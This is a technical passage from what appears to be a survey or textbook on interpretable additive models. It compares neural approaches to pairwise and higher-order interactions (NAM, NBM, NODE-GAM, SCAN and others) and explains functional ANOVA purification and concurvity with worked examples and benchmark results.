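Splines and boosted trees need a list of pairs before they can fit any surfaces. A neural network can choose the features for each term while it fits the term, because gradient descent, its training method, adjusts all the model's parameters together in small steps that reduce the error. This is useful when there are hundreds of features, or when some terms depend on three or more features and there are too many candidates to list. But on datasets of ordinary size, networks have predicted about as well as EBMs.

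### A small network for each feature

In a neural additive model (NAM), which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, each shape function is a small neural network that takes one feature and returns one number. All the networks train together, so a NAM needs no backfitting.

The pair version, NA²M, adds a network with two inputs for every pair of features. Since p features form p(p − 1)/2 pairs, 700 features would need about 245,000 of these networks, each typically with more than 6,000 weights. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2024) give a total of 850 million weights for 500 features.

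Better programming shortens training, but the amount of computation still grows just as fast with the number of features. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, joined the small networks into one large network in which most connections are zero, so that a graphics processor (GPU) could compute them all at once. On a wine dataset with 12 features, this cut the training time of a model with every pair of features from 17.6 minutes to 0.7.

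### Shared basis functions

A neural basis model (NBM) builds all its curves from the same parts. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, write the shape function of feature j as

fⱼ(xⱼ) = aⱼ₁·h₁(xⱼ) + aⱼ₂·h₂(xⱼ) + … + aⱼ₁₀₀·h₁₀₀(xⱼ)

In an NBM, each feature's curve is a weighted sum of basis functions, as in a spline. A single network learns the 100 basis functions from the data, and all features share them, each with its own weights. The shared network has about 63,000 parameters, and each feature adds 101 more, compared with about 6,400 per feature in a NAM. The two models are about the same size with 10 features, but with 1,000 features the NAM is 39 times as large.

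Sharing also makes the curves more stable. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on California house prices, changing only the random starting values. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the curves, was 0.99 for the NAM and 0.20 for the NBM. The NAM's curves diverged most where data were sparse. The NBM's curves could still be wrong in those regions, since the shared functions may extrapolate the same way every time.

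The pair version, NB²M, learns 200 shared functions of two inputs and gives each pair 200 weights. This saves memory but not computation, because the model still runs the shared network on every pair. For 500 features, Kishimoto and colleagues count 25 million weights but 9.7 billion multiplications for each case. That is 11 times as many multiplications as NA²M needs, because the shared network is larger than NA²M's separate networks.

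Data in which most values are zero, such as word counts, are an exception. The network can compute its output for zero once and reuse it for every absent word. On news articles with 146,016 word features, an NBM without pairs processed about 9,000 articles per second, compared with 23 for a NAM.

### Choosing features during training

Kishimoto and colleagues avoid listing the pairs by fixing the number of terms, for example at 500 curves and 500 surfaces, and learning which features each term uses during training. At first, every input to a term is a weighted average of all the features. The weights come from trainable scores divided by a number called the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on the feature with the highest score. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 training steps, after which each input uses only its highest-scoring feature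 and the networks continue training. With 500 features, this reduces NA²M from 850 million parameters to 7.5 million.

Kishimoto and colleagues found that choosing features during training usually worked better than choosing them beforehand with a filter, which keeps the features that are individually most informative about the label. On recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, a NAM with 50 curves was 92.6% accurate with features chosen during training and 74.7% accurate with features chosen by the filter. The filter did better on one of six datasets, but in principle it cannot find features that matter only through an interaction.

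*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) applies the same idea to decision trees with softened cuts, which gradient descent can train. Each tree starts with a weighted average of the features and ends with one feature, or two in the pair version, as the annealing temperature falls from 1 to 0. The trees form layers, and later trees also use the outputs of earlier ones. This could create unwanted interactions, since a tree for the temperature feature that received the output of a tree for hour would depend on both features. The model therefore multiplies each connection by a gate that measures how much the two trees' choices of features overlap. By the end of the selection phase, the gate is 1 if the trees use the same features and 0 otherwise.

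On eight datasets with 6,000 to 300,000 cases, the pair version of NODE-GAM and the EBM performed about equally well. On five datasets with more than 500,000 cases, NODE-GAM's error was 3.6% lower than the EBM's on average, and 7.3% lower on Higgs, a particle physics dataset. These results predate the 2024 changes to the EBM's boosting. The EBM failed to run on a sixth large dataset, which has 2,000 features, but Kishimoto and colleagues later ran it there.

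NODE-GAM can also learn from cases without labels. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the feature values, trained the model to reconstruct them, and then trained it further on a small number of labelled cases. When at most 10% of the cases had labels, this version beat the EBM on three of six datasets, by up to 10%.

### Switching terms off

GRAND-SLAMIN takes the opposite approach, starting with every candidate term and removing most of them during training. Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues, in *GRAND-SLAMIN Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, multiply each main effect fⱼ by a gate zⱼ, which is 1 if the model keeps the term and 0 if it does not. Each pair also has a gate of its own, zⱼₖ, and the model multiplies the surface fⱼₖ by one of these expressions:

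| Rule | Multiplier of the surface |
|---|---|
| No heredity | zⱼₖ |
| Weak heredity | (zⱼ + zₖ − zⱼ·zₖ)·zⱼₖ |
| Strong heredity | zⱼ·zₖ·zⱼₖ |

Gradient descent cannot train a gate that switches abruptly between 0 and 1, so during training each gate is a smooth function that can reach both values exactly. One penalty grows with the number of open gates, and another pushes partly open gates towards 0 or 1. Once a gate closes, the software stops computing its term, which makes training up to ten times faster. The shape functions are softened decision trees, as in NODE-GAM.

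Under strong heredity, this model can still include a pure interaction such as XOR by opening both main-effect gates and leaving the two curves flat. The two extra gates increase the penalty, so a pure interaction needs stronger evidence.

All the terms have to fit in memory at the start, so when there are more than about 100,000 pairs, Ibrahim and colleagues first fit a small decision tree to each pair and keep the pairs with the highest AUC, for example the top 10,000. Unlike FAST, this screening can rank a pair higher because of strong main effects, and its ordinary trees can miss XOR interactions.

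### Detecting interactions first

Sparse interaction additive networks (SIANs) use one network to find the interactions and another to fit them. Enouen and Liu proceed as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the features.
2. Score single features, then pairs, then larger groups, using an extension of ArchDetect averaged over held-out cases.
3. Score a larger group only if enough of its subgroups, about half in their experiments, passed a threshold.
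4. Train an additive model with one small network for each group that passed.

The third step is a heredity rule, but unlike a rule about main effects, it does not exclude parity. Under three-feature parity, the four-point difference of any two features has the same large magnitude for both values of the third feature, but opposite signs. ArchDetect squares the differences before averaging them, so they do not cancel, and all three pairs pass. However, the method can only find interactions that the first network has learned.

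### When pairs are not enough

The number of possible terms grows much faster for triples than for pairs:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
| 700 | 244,650 | 56.9 million | 9.9 billion |

A model with every pair can still explain none of the variance in a parity function, but most three-way interactions are less extreme. For example, the product of three independent features, each with mean m and standard deviation 1, can be expanded by writing each feature as m plus its deviation from the mean. The main effects then have a total variance of 3m⁴, the pair terms 3m², and the three-way term 1. The three-way term therefore accounts for 0.4% of the variance if m is 3, 14% if m is 1, and all of it if m is 0. Pairs are often enough when the features vary little relative to their means.

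Forest data provide a real example where pairs are not enough. The task is to use 54 features of a piece of land to predict which of seven types of forest covers it. Radenovic and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 73.7% with curves alone, 89.1% with pairs and 96.3% with triples, close to the 96.9% of an unrestricted network. On their other six datasets, pairs were enough to match or beat the unrestricted models.

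Enouen and Liu varied the maximum number of features per term. The table shows the mean squared error on their five regression datasets.

| Dataset | One feature | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 |
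| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 |

On most of the datasets, adding three-feature terms helped much less than adding pairs did. On household energy use, every kind of interaction made the predictions worse, probably because the extra terms fitted noise.

The benefit of triples also depends on the type of shape function. When Enouen and Liu extended NODE-GAM to triples, its error on house prices fell by 21%, from 0.222 to 0.175. Their own network included a triple of latitude, longitude and the population of a census block. On the rural coast of northern California, a large population indicates a denser area with more expensive houses. The relationship differs in Los Angeles and San Francisco because the census divides cities into smaller blocks. A pair term for latitude and longitude can raise or lower the predicted prices in a region, but it cannot change the effect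 of population there.

### How SCAN finds terms of any size

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, let training decide both how many features a term has and which ones. The model's score is a weighted sum of a few hundred basis functions:

score = w₁·M₁(x) + w₂·M₂(x) + …

Mₜ(x) = σ(α₁ₜ·B₁ₜ(x₁) + α₂ₜ·B₂ₜ(x₂) + … + αₚₜ·Bₚₜ(xₚ))

Each Bⱼₜ depends on one feature and moves smoothly from one level to another around a threshold. The selection weights αⱼₜ are positive and add up to 1 within each basis function. The outer function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the formula that converts log-odds to probabilities.

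Everything inside σ is additive, so the interactions come from the nonlinearity of σ, just as additive log-odds produce interactions in probability. Suppose three features have nonzero weights, and each contributes 2 to the sum when it is high and −12 when it is low. If all three are high, the sum is 6 and Mₜ is 0.998. If one is low, the sum is −8 and Mₜ is 0.0003. The basis function is therefore close to 1 only when all three features are high, which is a three-way interaction.

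To keep the terms small, most selection weights have to be close to zero. SCAN computes the weights of basis function t as

αₜ = softmax(Θₜ/T + g/T_g)

where softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. Θₜ contains one score per feature for this basis function, and g contains one score per feature that all basis functions share. T and T_g are the local and global temperatures. The effect of the local temperature is easy to see with three features whose scores in Θₜ are 1, 0.8 and 0, ignoring g:

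| Local temperature | Selection weights | Features left after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00004 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 1 |

After training, SCAN truncates the selection weights by setting every weight of 0.01 or less to zero. It then adds basis functions with the same remaining features into one term. Finally, it moves parts of these terms between orders so that each term has a unique form.

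Both temperatures start at 3 and fall gradually during about the first 60% of training. If they started low, each basis function's random starting values would determine which features it settled on. Without the shared scores, every basis function has to learn separately that a feature is irrelevant, and with hundreds of basis functions, many irrelevant features are included by chance.

Much of SCAN's accuracy comes from its smooth steps, a tree-like component. When Park and colleagues replaced them with small neural networks, the error on California house prices rose from 0.471 to 0.556.

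Fitting larger terms also takes more data. Park and colleagues prove that SCAN's squared error shrinks at the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. For functions without sudden jumps, this rate is n^(−2/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features in the largest true term. Halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many cases if d is 1, 4 times if d is 2 and 5.7 times if d is 3. They assume that training finds the best possible fit, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

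### How well SCAN recovers the true terms

Park and colleagues tested SCAN on three artificial functions of 50 features, only the first ten of which can affect the outcome. They ranked the terms by how much each varied across the cases and computed the AUC, which here is the chance that a true term ranks above a false one. On the first function, SCAN scored 0.98 for single features, 0.93 for pairs and 0.94 for triples, while the EBM scored 0.93 for single features and 0.81 for pairs. On the other two functions, SCAN's scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and it had the highest score in every comparison. None of the other additive models included triples.

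SCAN is much better at discarding irrelevant features than at identifying which relevant ones interact in threes, so its score for triples is less impressive than it looks. Fifty features form 19,600 triples, and all but 120 of them contain at least one of the 40 irrelevant features. A method that only separated relevant from irrelevant features would therefore score well. When Park and colleagues used just the ten relevant features of the first function, the AUC fell to 0.73 for pairs and 0.59 for triples, where 0.5 is chance.

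SCAN keeps its terms small. The largest true terms in the three functions have four, four and five features, and SCAN's largest terms averaged 5.0, 4.6 and 5.8. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had single trees that used 37 to 40 features, even with a limit of six levels per tree. SCAN's predictions were also slightly more accurate.

### Training cost

The next table gives the training time for one pass through 10,000 cases and the peak memory use on a 24 GB GPU. ANOVA-T²PNN is an earlier pair network from the same research group.

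| Model | 10 features | 100 features | 300 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.25 s, 0.03 GB | 0.29 s, 0.09 GB | 0.45 s, 0.11 GB |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 1.66 s, 0.29 GB | 1.75 s, 0.35 GB | 1.88 s, 0.40 GB |
| NB²M | 0.39 s, 0.13 GB | 10.0 s, 10.48 GB | Out of memory |
| NA²M | 0.59 s, 0.05 GB | 20.9 s, 2.82 GB | Out of memory |
| ANOVA-T²PNN | 3.9 s, 0.03 GB | 398 s, 1.05 GB | 3,718 s, 9.34 GB |

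The large differences are between models that list every pair and models that choose features during training. SCAN is also four to seven times faster than NODE-GAM, although that ratio depends on the sizes chosen for the two models. The table understates the total computing time, because SCAN needs hundreds of passes and a search for good final temperatures. Park and colleagues did not time the EBM.

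### Many features and few cases

Madelon is an artificial dataset with 2,600 cases and 500 features, and its label depends on interactions among the only 20 relevant features. SCAN had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.818 for the EBM, 0.792 for NODE-GAM and 0.894 for XGBoost. SCAN, an additive model, therefore matched XGBoost, an unrestricted one, on a problem designed to be hard for additive models. An ordinary network reached only 0.605, so a method that first looks for interactions in such a network would probably have failed.

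Much of SCAN's advantage came from its temperatures and shared scores. With a fixed local temperature and no shared scores, its AUC was 0.656. Lowering the temperature during training raised the AUC to 0.785, and adding the shared scores with their own falling temperature raised it to 0.895. Park and colleagues did not test a version of SCAN limited to pairs, so the result does not show how much the larger terms contributed.

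They also applied SCAN to 12,502 gene-expression measurements, to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate a patient's breast cancer. The genes form about 78 million pairs. They trained the models on data from 306 patients, 57 of whom responded completely, and tested them on 182 other patients, 42 of whom responded completely. SCAN had an AUC of 0.726, the EBM 0.714 and NODE-GAM 0.654.

The difference between SCAN and the EBM is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs. With so few test patients, each AUC also has a standard error of about 0.05, so these data cannot show which is better.

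After negligible terms were dropped, SCAN's model contained 53 main effects, seven pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. A biologist could examine a list this short, but should treat the interactions as hypotheses. With only 57 complete responses and millions of candidate pairs, some convincing patterns will appear by chance, and Park and colleagues did not test whether the same pairs recur in other patients.

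### When to choose a network

An EBM is the better starting point for data with fewer than about 100 features and no more than a few hundred thousand cases. NODE-GAM did not improve on it for data of this size, and Kishimoto and colleagues say that the advantages of their method fade below 100 features. Networks also need more tuning. On one split of the Madelon data, SCAN's AUC ranged from 0.784 to 0.916 depending on its two final temperatures.

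A network is worth trying when there are several hundred features with mostly nonzero values, more than half a million cases, or many cases without labels. It is also worth trying for problems with more than two classes, because the EBM versions tested by Radenovic and colleagues and by Kishimoto and colleagues could not fit pairs for them. Terms of three or more features are worth trying once there is evidence that pairs are not enough, such as boosted trees predicting clearly better when each tree can use more than two features.

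Published comparisons are a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because the developers of each network ran them and did not always get the best performance from the other models. On the Higgs data, Enouen and Liu report a lower AUC for XGBoost (0.740) than for their network without interactions (0.771). Chang and colleagues found the reverse on the same data, with an error rate of 23.3% for XGBoost and 29.7% for NODE-GAM without interactions. The tree models in Enouen and Liu's comparison were probably poorly tuned.

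The comparison should also include a simple linear model. On two of Kishimoto and colleagues' six datasets, which have 2,000 and 5,000 features, ordinary logistic regression was more accurate than every GAM, network and tree model they tested.

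## Separating main effects from interactions so that each graph has one meaning

Once a model contains surfaces as well as curves, two people can plot the same model and get contradictory graphs. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a short example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁·(x₂ + 2)

Each side is the sum of a curve for x₁, a curve for x₂ and a surface, and both sides give the same value in every case. The curve for x₁ rises on the left but falls on the right, where the surface compensates for the change. A third version, (x₁ + 1)·(x₂ + 1) − 1, has no curves. Collecting more data cannot help us choose between these versions, because their predictions are identical. The version a reader sees depends on arbitrary details of training, such as a network's random starting values.

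Ordinary regression has a milder form of the problem. In a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ + d·x₁·x₂, the coefficient b is the slope of x₁ when x₂ is zero. If x₂ is a temperature, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes b and can reverse its sign. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) argue against interpreting a model with interactions before choosing a rule for what belongs in the main-effect curves and what belongs in the interaction surfaces. They recommend the functional ANOVA as that rule, and their purification algorithm applies it to a fitted model.

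### The functional ANOVA conditions

The functional ANOVA writes a function of two features as

F(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

and gives every combination of values a weight w(x₁, x₂), for example its share of the cases. It then sets two conditions. Each curve must have a weighted average of zero. The surface must have a weighted average of zero along every row and every column, so that for each value of x₁

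Σ w(x₁, x₂)·f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0, summing over x₂

and likewise for each value of x₂, summing over x₁. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums. A three-feature term must average zero along each of its three directions.

Multiplying the row condition by any function g(x₁) and adding up the rows shows that the surface is uncorrelated with g(x₁). The same holds for functions of x₂, so a curve in either feature can't capture any of the surface. König and colleagues prove that the surface is exactly what remains of F after subtracting its best additive fit.

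These conditions leave only one possible split. If there were two, the differences between their terms would satisfy d₀ + d₁(x₁) + d₂(x₂) + d₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0. Then d₁₂ would equal minus a sum of functions it is uncorrelated with, so it must be zero. That leaves d₁(x₁) + d₂(x₂) = −d₀. If every combination of values can occur, x₁ can change while x₂ stays fixed, so d₁ must be constant, and because its average is zero, it is zero. The same argument applies to d₂. This last step fails when some combinations cannot occur, and strongly dependent features come close to that.

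For the opening example, let both features be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In their paper on SCAN, Park and colleagues start from each of the two versions and arrive at the same result:

5/4 + (3/2)·(x₁ − 1/2) + (3/2)·(x₂ − 1/2) + (x₁ − 1/2)·(x₂ − 1/2)

With x₂ held fixed, the slope of the score in x₁ is 1 + x₂. The main effect's slope, 3/2, is the average of 1 + x₂ over the population. If x₂ averaged −3 instead, the main effect's slope would be −2. A downward curve can therefore still be correct, but its direction now depends on the data rather than on an accident of training.

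### Purification step by step

The algorithm works on models whose surfaces are tables, such as an EBM or any other sum of small trees:

1. Compute the weighted mean of each row of a pair table. Subtract it from every cell in the row and add it to the row feature's curve at that value.
2. Do the same for the columns and the column feature's curve.
3. Repeat both steps until every row and column mean is zero, because subtracting the column means can disturb the row means.
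4. When all the pair tables are finished, subtract the weighted mean of each curve and add it to the constant.

If the model has three-feature terms, the algorithm purifies them first and moves their means into the pair tables.

Purification adds whatever it subtracts from one term to another, so no prediction changes. It also preserves the four-point differences in each table, because row and column means cancel in them, so it cannot create or remove an interaction. Averaging several models and then purifying gives the same result as purifying each and then averaging, so an EBM that averages 14 copies can be purified once, after averaging.

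A score that is 1 when two yes/no features are both present and 0 otherwise can be written with the whole score in the pair table and both curves at zero. If all four cells are equally common, the row means are 0 without x₁ and 0.5 with it. Moving these means into the curve for x₁ gives that curve a step of 0.5 and leaves 0 and 0 in the first row of the table and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The column means are now −0.25 and 0.25. Moving those into the curve for x₂ leaves 0.25 or −0.25 in every cell, and every row and column mean is zero.

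The first two rows below show the result for this population and for one where only 20% of cases have x₂. In the third population, the features are associated: 15% of cases have both, 35% have only x₁, 5% have only x₂ and 45% have neither.

| Population | Constant | Step for x₁ | Step for x₂ | Pair table: neither | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells equally common | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
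| x₁ in 50%, x₂ in 20%, independent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| x₁ in 50%, x₂ in 20%, associated | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.63 | 0.21 |

In the second population, adding x₁ raises the score by 1 for the 20% of people who have x₂ and does nothing for the rest, so its average effect is 0.2. The function is the same as in the first row. A main effect therefore depends on the population as well as the function, and two hospitals that run the same model on different patients should expect different curves.

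A positive entry in the pair table also doesn't mean that the combination raises the score. In the first population, people with neither feature have an entry of 0.25, but their score is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. In any purified two-by-two table that contains an interaction, the "both" and "neither" cells share one sign and the other two cells have the opposite sign, because each row and column must average zero. A score that is 1 when at least one feature is present gives the table in the first row with every sign reversed. Lengerich and colleagues point out that AND and OR, which look like different interactions, are both XOR plus main effects.

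The third population needs repeated passes. The step for x₁ is 0.30 after the first pass, 0.169 after the second and 0.161 after the third, and it converges to 0.16. The paper includes a theorem that the amount left to move at least halves in every iteration, but convergence is slower than this when features are strongly correlated. With two yes/no features whose correlation is r, each pass over the rows and columns leaves r² of the error, so at r = 0.9 a pass removes only 19%. The computation takes little time either way, but the software should stop when the means are close to zero rather than after a fixed number of passes.

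### What purification changed in real models

Lengerich and colleagues compared GA2Ms with ordinary boosted trees two levels deep, which are not trained to put main effects in the curves. One task was to imitate COMPAS, a commercial reoffending risk score used in bail decisions in the United States. Many of the boosted trees' main effects had the opposite sign to those of a GAM and a GA2M trained on the same data, but the models largely agreed after purification. An auditor who read the unpurified curves could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which defendants the score rates as high risk.

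When boosted trees were fit to California house prices, their unpurified surface for latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this peak and showed that it came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

The GA2M changed less, as expected, because it fits the curves first. Its age curve for deaths in intensive care hardly changed. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many of the pairs, changed considerably, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the choice of weights. So fitting in two stages reduces the need for purification but doesn't eliminate it.

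Some of the purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change a model's predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the interaction surfaces, where it is harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree models fit noisy interactions and need to smooth them more strongly.

The same ambiguity can mislead researchers who design simulations. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests can find interactions between genetic variants, using several artificial scenarios. In "interaction only", the coefficients on the two variants and their product were 0, 0 and 1, and in "synergistic" they were all 1. After purification with equal weights, the two scenarios have the same interaction but different main effects, which are 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The forests' better results on some scenarios therefore reflected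 a tendency to favor variants with strong main effects, and were weaker evidence than they seemed of an ability to find interactions.

### Which weights to use

For the associated population, the three rows of the table show three ways of weighting the same model. Weighting all cells equally gives a step of 0.50 for x₁. Weighting each cell by the product of the two features' marginal frequencies gives 0.20, and weighting by the observed joint distribution gives 0.16.

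Equal weights are the hardest to defend. Here they overstate the average effect of x₁ by a factor of 2.5, because they treat x₂ as present in half the population. For continuous features, the result also depends on the bins. Equal weights match the product of the marginals if each bin holds the same number of cases, but with bins of equal width, a nearly empty bin counts as much as a crowded one.

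Using the product of the marginals gives a main effect that shows how much the score would change on average if x₁ changed for everyone and nothing else did. In a GA2M, this main effect is the centred partial dependence curve that the H-statistic uses, so it too relies on predictions for combinations that may never occur.

The observed joint distribution uses only combinations that occur, and Lengerich and colleagues consider it the right choice in principle. But its curves are easy to misread as average effects. In the example, the curves for x₁ and x₂ rise by 0.16 and 0.70, while the average effects of adding each feature are 0.20 and 0.50. Three quarters of the people with x₂ also have x₁ and so score 1, and most of the effect is assigned to the curve for x₂. An interaction surface can also look negligible even when the model depends on it, as it would for y = x₁·x₂ at a correlation of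 0.9.

Rare cells also make a heat map harder to interpret. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for categorical features under any dependence. For two yes/no features, each entry in the purified table is plus or minus a constant divided by the cell's share of the cases, so the strongest colour marks the rarest cell. In the third row of the table, the constant is 0.0315, and dividing it by 0.05 gives the 0.63 for people with only x₂.

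This can mislead in practice. *pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) modelled how long people take to complete online questionnaires, using a model that keeps its surfaces pure during training. Questionnaires were divided by the length of their text questions and of their choice questions. The interaction took 3.7 minutes off the predicted time when both were long and 1.7 minutes off when both were short. Analysts found the first reduction surprising, particularly because it was the larger, and concluded that respondents lose patience. The table does show that long questionnaires take less time than the two curves alone would predict, and lost patience may be the reason. But purity forces the two interaction effects to have the same sign, and it puts the larger reduction in the rarer of the two cells.

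Estimating the joint distribution is easier for a GA2M than critics of purification suggest, because each pair table needs only the number of cases in each of its own cells. The counts can still be unreliable in cells with few cases. Adding the same small amount to every cell, which Lengerich and colleagues call Laplace weighting, is a compromise between using these counts and weighting all cells equally. The choice of weights doesn't affect the predictions, so a model builder can purify with both the product of the marginals and the joint distribution. A curve that differs much between the two is a warning that dependence between the features matters. The graph's caption should state which weights were used.

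### When the features depend on each other

When the features are independent, no pass has to be repeated. The main effect of x₁ is the average score at each value of x₁, minus the overall average. The pure interaction is the score minus the average at that value of x₁ and the average at that value of x₂, plus the overall average. The terms are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score.

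When features are dependent, these formulas count shared information twice, much as naive Bayes does. In the associated population, the average score is 0.30 for people with x₁ and 0 for people without it. For x₂, the averages are 0.75 and 0. The differences of 0.30 and 0.75 are larger than the 0.16 and 0.70 in the table, and the leftover surface no longer averages zero along its rows.

Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007) handles this case by requiring each term to be uncorrelated only with functions of a subset of its own features, a condition known as hierarchical orthogonality. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states that the answer is unique if the density is bounded and stays above some positive number over the whole range. For categorical features, the same team shows that uniqueness can fail when some combinations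 never occur.

Terms that share no such relationship may be correlated, such as the curves for x₁ and x₂, or the surface for x₁ and x₂ and the curve for x₃. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, stresses that the absence of correlation between all terms follows from independence of the inputs, and that an analyst cannot simply impose it. This matters for importance charts. In the associated population, the two curves account for 5% and 61% of the variance of the score, and the surface accounts for 25%. The other 9% comes from the correlation between the curves and belongs to neither.

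When a tree model is too large for counting cells to be practical, the TreeHFD algorithm estimates the decomposition from a sample without first estimating the density, according to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026). It works only with shallow trees.

### Concurvity

Purification gives a function one set of graphs, but it can't identify the right function when several fit the data equally well. Suppose x₂ is almost a copy of x₁. The models 2·x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 10·x₁ − 8·x₂ then make nearly the same predictions for every real case. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they would predict 2, 0 and 18, but hardly any such cases exist to test them on. None of the models has an interaction surface, so purification leaves all three unchanged.

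Statisticians call this concurvity, which means that some function of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. A model can then add any multiple of that function to one curve and subtract its equivalent from the others. The features need not be correlated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is a standard normal variable and x₂ is its absolute value, so their correlation is zero. When the outcome was x₂, a neural additive model spread the effect over both features, and the two fitted curves had a correlation of 0.92 over the data.

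More realistic cases are harder to spot. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulate an outcome that depends directly on three of seven features, X₁, X₅ and X₆. Since X₅ is close to the square of X₃, a model can use a curve in X₃ instead of X₅. A model with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528, and one with X₃ in place of X₅ had 0.539. This difference is about the same size as the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.01), so test error gives little help in telling the two models apart.

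Concurvity can also reverse the slope of a curve. In the tensor-product paper, Park and colleagues predicted whether the person in a photograph was male from 39 other attributes. Their model had no pair terms and its curves were unique, yet "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" could count as evidence that the person was male. Forcing both curves to slope the other way left the accuracy about the same, probably because many of the other attributes carry the same information.

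Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ · average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

If every correlation is zero, no combination of the nonzero curves can cancel, so perfect concurvity is impossible. When x₂ was an exact copy of x₁, the penalty made the network use one of them, chosen arbitrarily, and drop the other. A moderate λ did this without reducing accuracy. When the correlation was 0.9 and only x₁ mattered, the network usually kept x₁. In the absolute-value example, the correlation between the curves fell from 0.92 to −0.03. The penalty also helped a forecasting model whose daily and weekly patterns contained large oscillations that cancelled each other.

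The penalty works best when one of the competing features is redundant, which is how these tests were set up. If the true score is x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.9, the correct curves also have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty counts against them. A model that used 1.9·x₁ alone would incur no penalty and leave only 5% of the score's variance unexplained. Its graphs would be stable but would wrongly show that x₂ has no effect.

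Curves with zero correlation can still depend on each other in other ways. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1·x₁ − 0.1·x₂, again with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. As λ increased, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so neither showed the separate contribution of its feature. They suggest using penalties that detect nonlinear dependence, and showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one. The second suggestion is more useful, because an expert can sometimes choose between models when the data give no basis for choosing. Anyone fitting such a model should at least check how well the other features predict each curve. The R package mgcv reports a measure of this, but Siems and colleagues knew of no neural GAM software that did.

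### Building the constraint into training

Purification corrects a model after training. The alternative is a model that can only produce pure terms.

The tensor-product network of Park, Kong and colleagues, ANOVA-TPNN, does this with basis functions that average zero whatever their parameters. Each one moves smoothly from one level to another as its feature increases:

φ(x) = 1 − s(x) + c·s(x), with c = −(1 − η)/η

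where s is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 and η is its average over the data. The average of φ is then 1 − η − (1 − η) = 0. A surface is a weighted sum of products such as φ(x₁)·φ(x₂), and since each factor averages zero over its own feature, so does the product. This corresponds to weighting by the product of the marginals.

To measure stability, the team trained each model on ten random samples of the data and computed how much its terms varied relative to their size, so a lower score means a more stable model. On California house prices, ANOVA-TPNN with pairs scored 0.035, NA²M 0.071 and NB²M 0.075, and ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable on all nine datasets. The constraint probably doesn't fully explain this, because ANOVA-TPNN also scored lowest on the house prices when the models had no pair terms and only constants could move between terms (0.012, against 0.045 for NA²M and 0.039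 for NB²M). But the team reports that ANOVA-TPNN's terms became highly unstable without the constraint.

The sizes of an unconstrained network's terms are also a poor guide to which effects are real. On three artificial functions, ranking main effects and pairs by size picked out the true ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 for ANOVA-TPNN. For the unconstrained networks, the AUC was about 0.5, which is chance, for NB²M and between 0.31 and 0.38 for NA²M. Anyone who ranks the terms of such a network should purify them first.

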